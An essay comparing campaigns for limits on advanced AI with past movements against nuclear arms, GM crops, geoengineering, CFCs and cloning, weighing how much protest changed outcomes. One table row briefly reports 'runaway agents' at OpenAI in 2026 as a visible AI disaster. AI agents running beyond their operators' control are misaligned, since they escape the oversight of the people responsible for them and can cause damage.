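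Historians disagree about how much the policy changed and why. Some of Reagan's biographers think he had hated nuclear weapons all along and needed no persuading. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that Reagan fought the freeze hard, even blaming Soviet agents for it, but adapted his arms control policy to the public mood. William Knoblauch's *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* also looks at activists' influence on popular culture. According to a 2018 review in *Essays in History*, Knoblauch takes a position between those who think protest forced Reagan to change course and those who think it failed.

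In the 1980s, the columnist Charles Krauthammer argued that a nuclear freeze would weaken deterrence, delay arms control and remove "any leverage we might have" to bring about arms reductions (quoted in Partisan Review, 1986). The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* argued that the Soviet Union was ahead and that inspectors would struggle to verify a freeze. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) doubted that even a perfectly verified freeze would reduce the risk of war, because it would make the recent shift in the balance of forces permanent.

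The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is the best test of Krauthammer's argument. The Soviet Union had aimed new missiles at Western Europe, and NATO responded by starting to deploy American ones in late 1983, despite some of the largest protests in European history. Under the treaty, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and the United States with no medium-range missiles to trade for them, so Krauthammer seems to have been right about leverage in this case.

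However, protest also contributed to the same treaty. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, traces the administration's early moves toward talks on these missiles to pressure from West European leaders, who faced protests at home. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Many observers thought he meant the offer to be refused, but it became the basis of the treaty once Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was willing to accept it. The protests help explain why Reagan made the offer, and the American missiles help explain why the Soviets accepted it, but it is hard to imagine the treaty without Gorbachev, whose rise to power did not result from any American campaign.

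Some of the limits have since lapsed. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 (*Scrap nukes before our luck runs out*, The Korea Times, 2026).

### Copying the freeze for AI

Lovely wants AI campaigners to make one clear demand of both superpowers and to stop leaving the subject to experts. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, treats looking to that movement as a sign of bad judgment. Rothman calls the people who want to freeze AI its most dogmatic opponents and repeats Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

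Krauthammer's objection applies differently to AI because the United States is ahead. American conservatives opposed a nuclear freeze partly because they thought it would lock in a Soviet advantage. An AI freeze would lock in an American advantage, so the Chinese government would have more reason to refuse it. An American who fears losing the race should find a verified freeze fairly attractive, unless they expect the American lead to grow or China to cheat.

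Stop the AI Race is the campaign that most resembles Forsberg's nuclear freeze. In November 2026, days before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, it rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters for a treaty between the United States and China that would ban superintelligence. One protester, a former software engineer, echoed Forsberg's reasoning about a mutual halt, pointing out that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and that if only the United States did, China would. About 150 people attended, according to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*.

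Irreplaceable, which organized the October "Freeze AI" walkout, has borrowed the nuclear freeze's name, but its demands are less simple. It wants politicians to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", which covers democracy, money and safety. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for building a base in 2026, agreeing on a shared program with unions, parents and churches in 2027, pressing candidates in 2028, and having binding federal rules by January 1, 2030. Forsberg's nuclear freeze campaign also planned to spend its first years away from Congress, but it lost control of the timing when politicians saw that the issue was popular. The same thing has already begun to happen with AI, since Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence a month before the walkout.

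The Democrats' interest in AI also resembles their interest in the nuclear freeze in 1984. At a party conference in Denver after the midterms, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced $1.1 million of research into how to talk to voters about AI. It had already spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that the group's co-founder, Rob Flaherty, said neither party had owned the issue at first and Trump had since given Democrats the lead. If a Democrat wins in 2028, campaigners may be glad of the alliance. If a Republican wins easily, their opponents will probably describe the result as the public's verdict on AI regulation, whatever voters' reasons were.

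### How Europe turned against GM crops

European resistance to GM crops came much closer to stopping a technology. Few Europeans had heard of GM food in the 1980s, and the companies that made it expected little trouble. In 1996 the first cargoes of American GM soybeans arrived, mixed with ordinary beans, so food makers could not separate them. That same year the British government admitted that people had probably caught the human form of mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease, from beef that officials had assured them was safe. In early 1997 Scottish scientists introduced Dolly, the cloned sheep. Neither involved GM crops, but both made people less willing to trust scientists and governments about food.

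Opposition to GM food grew quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, the share of people against it rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Environmental groups led the campaign, joined by consumer organizations, farmers and religious groups. They seldom needed large crowds; newspapers covered activists who occupied a Monsanto office dressed as superheroes, for example. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a comparison of protest movements, Harrison (2023) says the campaigners talked more about injustice than about risk and directed much of their anger at one American company, Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan".

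Supermarkets gave in to the campaign against GM food before governments did. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and by the following spring all its major competitors had promised to do the same. They had little reason to risk losing customers over GM soy, which made food only very slightly cheaper to produce and gave shoppers nothing they could taste or see. Monsanto spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign, but it sold seeds to farmers and needed to persuade shoppers, who were not its customers.

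Europe's political system then strengthened the effect. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and Green parties had joined some of the governments. In June 1999 five countries said they would block further approvals, and the EU approved no new GM product until 2004. Companies began to prefer one strict European rule to different rules in each country. American states could put similar pressure on AI companies, unless Congress pre-empts their laws.

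In the United States, the same companies sold the same crops with little resistance, and GM varieties now make up more than 90 percent of American corn and soybeans. Because the plants were the same, their danger cannot explain why they met less resistance there.

### Safety and the cost of refusing

Scientists have found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale are more dangerous to eat than other foods. The European Commission reached that view in 2010 after reviewing 25 years of research it had funded, and the American National Academies of Sciences did so in 2016 after looking at hundreds of studies. The best-known experiments that seemed to show harm, on rats fed GM potatoes in 1998 and GM maize in 2012, had serious flaws, and the journal that published the maize study retracted it.

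The critics had a better case about farming. British field trials that reported in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects around GM beet and oilseed rape than around ordinary crops, because farmers could spray the GM crops with stronger weedkillers. The trials found the opposite for maize. In the United States, heavy use of one weedkiller on GM fields produced weeds that survive it. Some opponents also disliked the power that patents gave to seed companies, a concern that food safety studies could not address.

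Estimates of the harm from rejecting GM crops are uncertain. In 2022 Emma Kovak and two colleagues calculated that if Europe had grown GM crops as widely as the United States does, higher yields would have spared land elsewhere and prevented emissions equal to 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 7.5 percent of the total from European farming. Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which favors such technologies, and the result depends heavily on how much forest farmers would have left standing.

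The harm to people may have been greater outside Europe. Zambia turned away American GM maize during a food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe. Golden Rice, which scientists engineered around 1999 to prevent the vitamin A deficiency that blinds and kills children, has barely reached farmers. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. They attributed the delay to opposition and regulation, but other researchers point out that the early versions contained too little of the vitamin's precursor and that some later ones yielded poorly. Campaigners are probably responsible for part of that loss, but nobody has shown how much.

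Europe's restrictions have lasted for more than 25 years. Since 2015 each EU country has been able to ban a GM crop that the EU has approved, and most have done so. European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and Harrison puts Europe's share of the world's GM crops at 0.05 percent. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soy a year for animal feed, so the restrictions have limited the growing of GM crops much more than their use in the food supply. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most GM rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Crops containing genes from unrelated species would stay under the old rules.

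### Geoengineering, CFCs and cloning

*Solar geoengineering* means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight away, most likely by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Its supporters think it could prevent trillions of dollars of damage from climate change. Opponents fear unpredictable effects on the weather and think the hope of a quick remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

A handful of groups stopped the best-known geoengineering experiments. In 2011 the British project SPICE postponed a test with a balloon and a hose, and more than 50 organizations signed a letter against it. The scientists canceled the test the next year, though they cited a conflict of interest over a patent. In 2021 Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental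 groups in objecting, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having flown the balloon.

Disapproval was enough to limit geoengineering research without a general ban, because universities care about their reputations and nobody stood to earn much from the research. It may not be enough for much longer, since in 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to geoengineering research, including small outdoor tests, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million from investors.

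Campaigners against CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, had help from industry. Environmental groups publicized the danger in 1974, when it was still a prediction, and within a few years the United States had announced a ban on most CFC spray cans. In Britain, Friends of the Earth organized a boycott, and aerosol makers dropped their opposition to tighter rules. By the mid-1980s the largest producer, DuPont, expected to profit from selling substitutes if every country had to stop using CFCs.

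Countries also stood to gain by acting alone. Harrison cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol would have cost the United States $21 billion and brought it $3.5 trillion in benefits from preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country had joined. A government facing benefits more than 160 times the costs does not need to trust its rivals. If AI is as dangerous as safety advocates think, a country that stopped building it would remove one source of danger to itself but remain exposed to everyone else's systems.

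Hardly anyone organized to defend human cloning when governments moved to restrict it. Within a year of the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, President Clinton had barred federal money for human cloning and 19 European countries had signed an agreement to prohibit it. No one has produced a confirmed human clone since, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the method on people would have meant many failed pregnancies, and couples could usually have had a child in some other way. Cloning is a clear example of restraint, but it is a weak guide to AI because AI has hundreds of millions of users and enormous investment.

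### How much difference did protest make?

Harrison tried to estimate the influence of protest in each of these cases and several others. Each estimate is the probability of the outcome with the protests minus the probability without them.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts specific emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard's geoengineering flight canceled | 30–60 |
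| Europe's halt on new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan moves toward a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| SPICE geoengineering test canceled | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |
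| Stricter international rules on CFCs, 1990 | 1–10 |

If Europe had an 80 percent chance of halting GM approvals with the protests, Harrison's range would imply a 30 to 50 percent chance without them. So even in one of the strongest cases, the halt might well have happened anyway. The estimate for the arms treaties, 5 to 15 points, is much smaller than Lovely's account of the freeze would suggest.

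Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases, asked experts to correct mistakes, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. The GM estimate has a better basis because it draws on a longer separate study. None of the numbers comes from a statistical model, since nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1990s without Greenpeace. They are one careful person's guesses, and the order of the list is more useful than the figures.

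The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the hours. Harrison looked for technologies that somebody had restrained and where protest might have contributed, which leaves out the failures. Western Europeans marched in enormous numbers against American missiles in 1983, but the missiles were deployed anyway. American campaigners fought GM crops for years with little effect. The list therefore shows that protest can help to limit a technology, but not how often protesters succeed.

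### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

AI Impacts, the research group which published the history of environmentalism, has collected cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations". Its *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Heninger, adds several to the ones above. Medical ethics has almost eliminated trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, although such trials might have brought Covid vaccines sooner. Governments gave up engineers' proposals to dig canals with nuclear explosions. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos went to prison.

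Some technologies on the list were not very tempting. Nuclear excavation, for example, leaves behind a radioactive canal. Geoengineering appealed to society as a whole but offered little to any one company. Biological weapons show that a treaty can fail to stop a technology, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

Heninger's most useful point is that stopping people from inventing a technology is easier than stopping them from copying it. New technologies tend to come from a few places with unusual concentrations of talent, money and good laws, and when regulation drives the work out of one of these places, it often does not restart elsewhere. If this holds for AI, it is another reason to expect limits on future models to work better than limits on existing ones.

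Heninger gives the same answer to Matthew Barnett's argument that a long pause would require worldwide surveillance. He replies that better training methods come from well-funded researchers, who would move to other fields if they could not profit from their discoveries. He admits that AI research is easy to do remotely, that software is easy to copy, and that bans on frightening technologies take a concerted effort. The pauses he has found lasted about 50 years at most, so they provide little evidence about a permanent ban. But 50 years is a long time in the AI debate, where many people expect the decisive events within ten.

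### What carries over to AI

The cases differ in ways that matter for AI, above all in who would lose money from restrictions, whether armies wanted the technology, whether something had visibly gone wrong, and how easy it would be to detect violations.

| | Who stood to profit | Military value | Visible disaster | Catching cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms | Contractors paid by the state | Very high | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Possible with inspectors |
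| GM crops in Europe | Seed companies | None | None from the crops | Easy, by testing the plant |
| Geoengineering | Almost nobody until recently | Low | None | Easy at large scale |
| CFCs | Chemical firms, which could switch | Low | Ozone hole, found in 1985 | Good, by sampling the air |
| Advanced AI | Some of the world's largest companies | High | OpenAI's runaway agents in 2026, with limited damage | Easier for chips than for software |

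Money is the most discouraging difference. Harrison wrote in 2023 that the biotech industry had probably outspent the AI industry on lobbying, with more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. That comparison is out of date, because the super PAC network Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). GM crops failed in Europe despite the industry's spending, but European shoppers had no use for them, while many people who worry about AI use it every day. AI companies also have no obvious substitute that would let them profit from a ban on their own product, as DuPont did.

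Sweden and Kazakhstan gave up nuclear weapons despite their military value, but both were small powers that could rely on larger ones. When the United States and the Soviet Union restrained themselves, each kept enough warheads to destroy the other. It is unclear how much AI a government would need to feel equally safe about stopping.

Visible accidents helped several campaigns, but they were not essential. Europeans rejected GM crops even though the crops had caused no disaster. A frightening story can also have some of the same effect as an accident, at least for a while. In December 1983, just after around 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, nuclear war briefly became the problem that Americans named most often in Gallup's survey, at 24 percent, nearly four times the July figure.

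Limits on AI would probably be harder to verify than limits on missiles but easier than limits on biological weapons. In the 2010s, scientists sampling the air discovered that a banned CFC was being made and traced much of it to eastern China, where production then fell. Governments could similarly track chips and data centers, but a copied model or a better training method leaves no such physical trace. The nuclear case gives some reason for hope, because part of the difficulty there was political. Skeptics in 1982 called a freeze impossible to verify, largely because the Soviets refused inspections, but five years later Gorbachev allowed American inspectors into Soviet missile bases.

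Each coalition also included a group that the other side could not easily do without. Reagan needed Catholic voters, Monsanto needed supermarkets, Harvard's scientists needed their advisory committee, and governments needed DuPont's chemists to replace CFCs. AI companies might similarly need their own engineers, the towns where they want to build, and Republicans in the Senate. Of these, towns have used their power most, but Understanding AI doubts that people who have stopped a data center in their own neighborhood will stay involved in wider arguments about AI. A company refused by one town can also try another, whereas Monsanto had no other British supermarkets to turn to.

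### Winning and being right

Several successful campaigns were wrong about the danger, or at least greatly exaggerated it. GM food appears to be as safe as other food, and Germany's reactors were much safer than the coal that replaced them. The campaigners against CFCs were right and succeeded. Doctors who warned about lead in gasoline in the 1920s were also right, but American drivers could still buy leaded gasoline in the 1990s. If mistaken campaigns win about as often as justified ones, winning is not evidence that the campaigners understood the technology.

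The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised this problem in a comment on Harrison's essay. Miller broadly supports nuclear power, GM crops and geoengineering, but thought AI campaigners should learn from the tactics of the people who fought these technologies. Harrison agreed, but accepted that a list with so many mistaken movements might make people wonder how well AI protesters reason too.

Separating tactics from aims is harder than Miller suggests, because the message that wins a campaign also tends to shape the law. Europeans objected to the idea of tampering with genes, so their rules regulated the method used to make a plant, with little regard for how risky the plant was. Breeders could use radiation to cause thousands of random mutations in seeds and sell the result under ordinary rules, while a plant with one precisely edited gene counted as a GM organism.

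AI safety advocates could win in the same way. Harrison advises campaigners to talk about injustice, which would attract the people Anton Leicht expects to take over a mass movement. Such a movement might well get strict limits on where companies put data centers and whom they can lay off, but a company could obey all of these limits and still train a system nobody can control.
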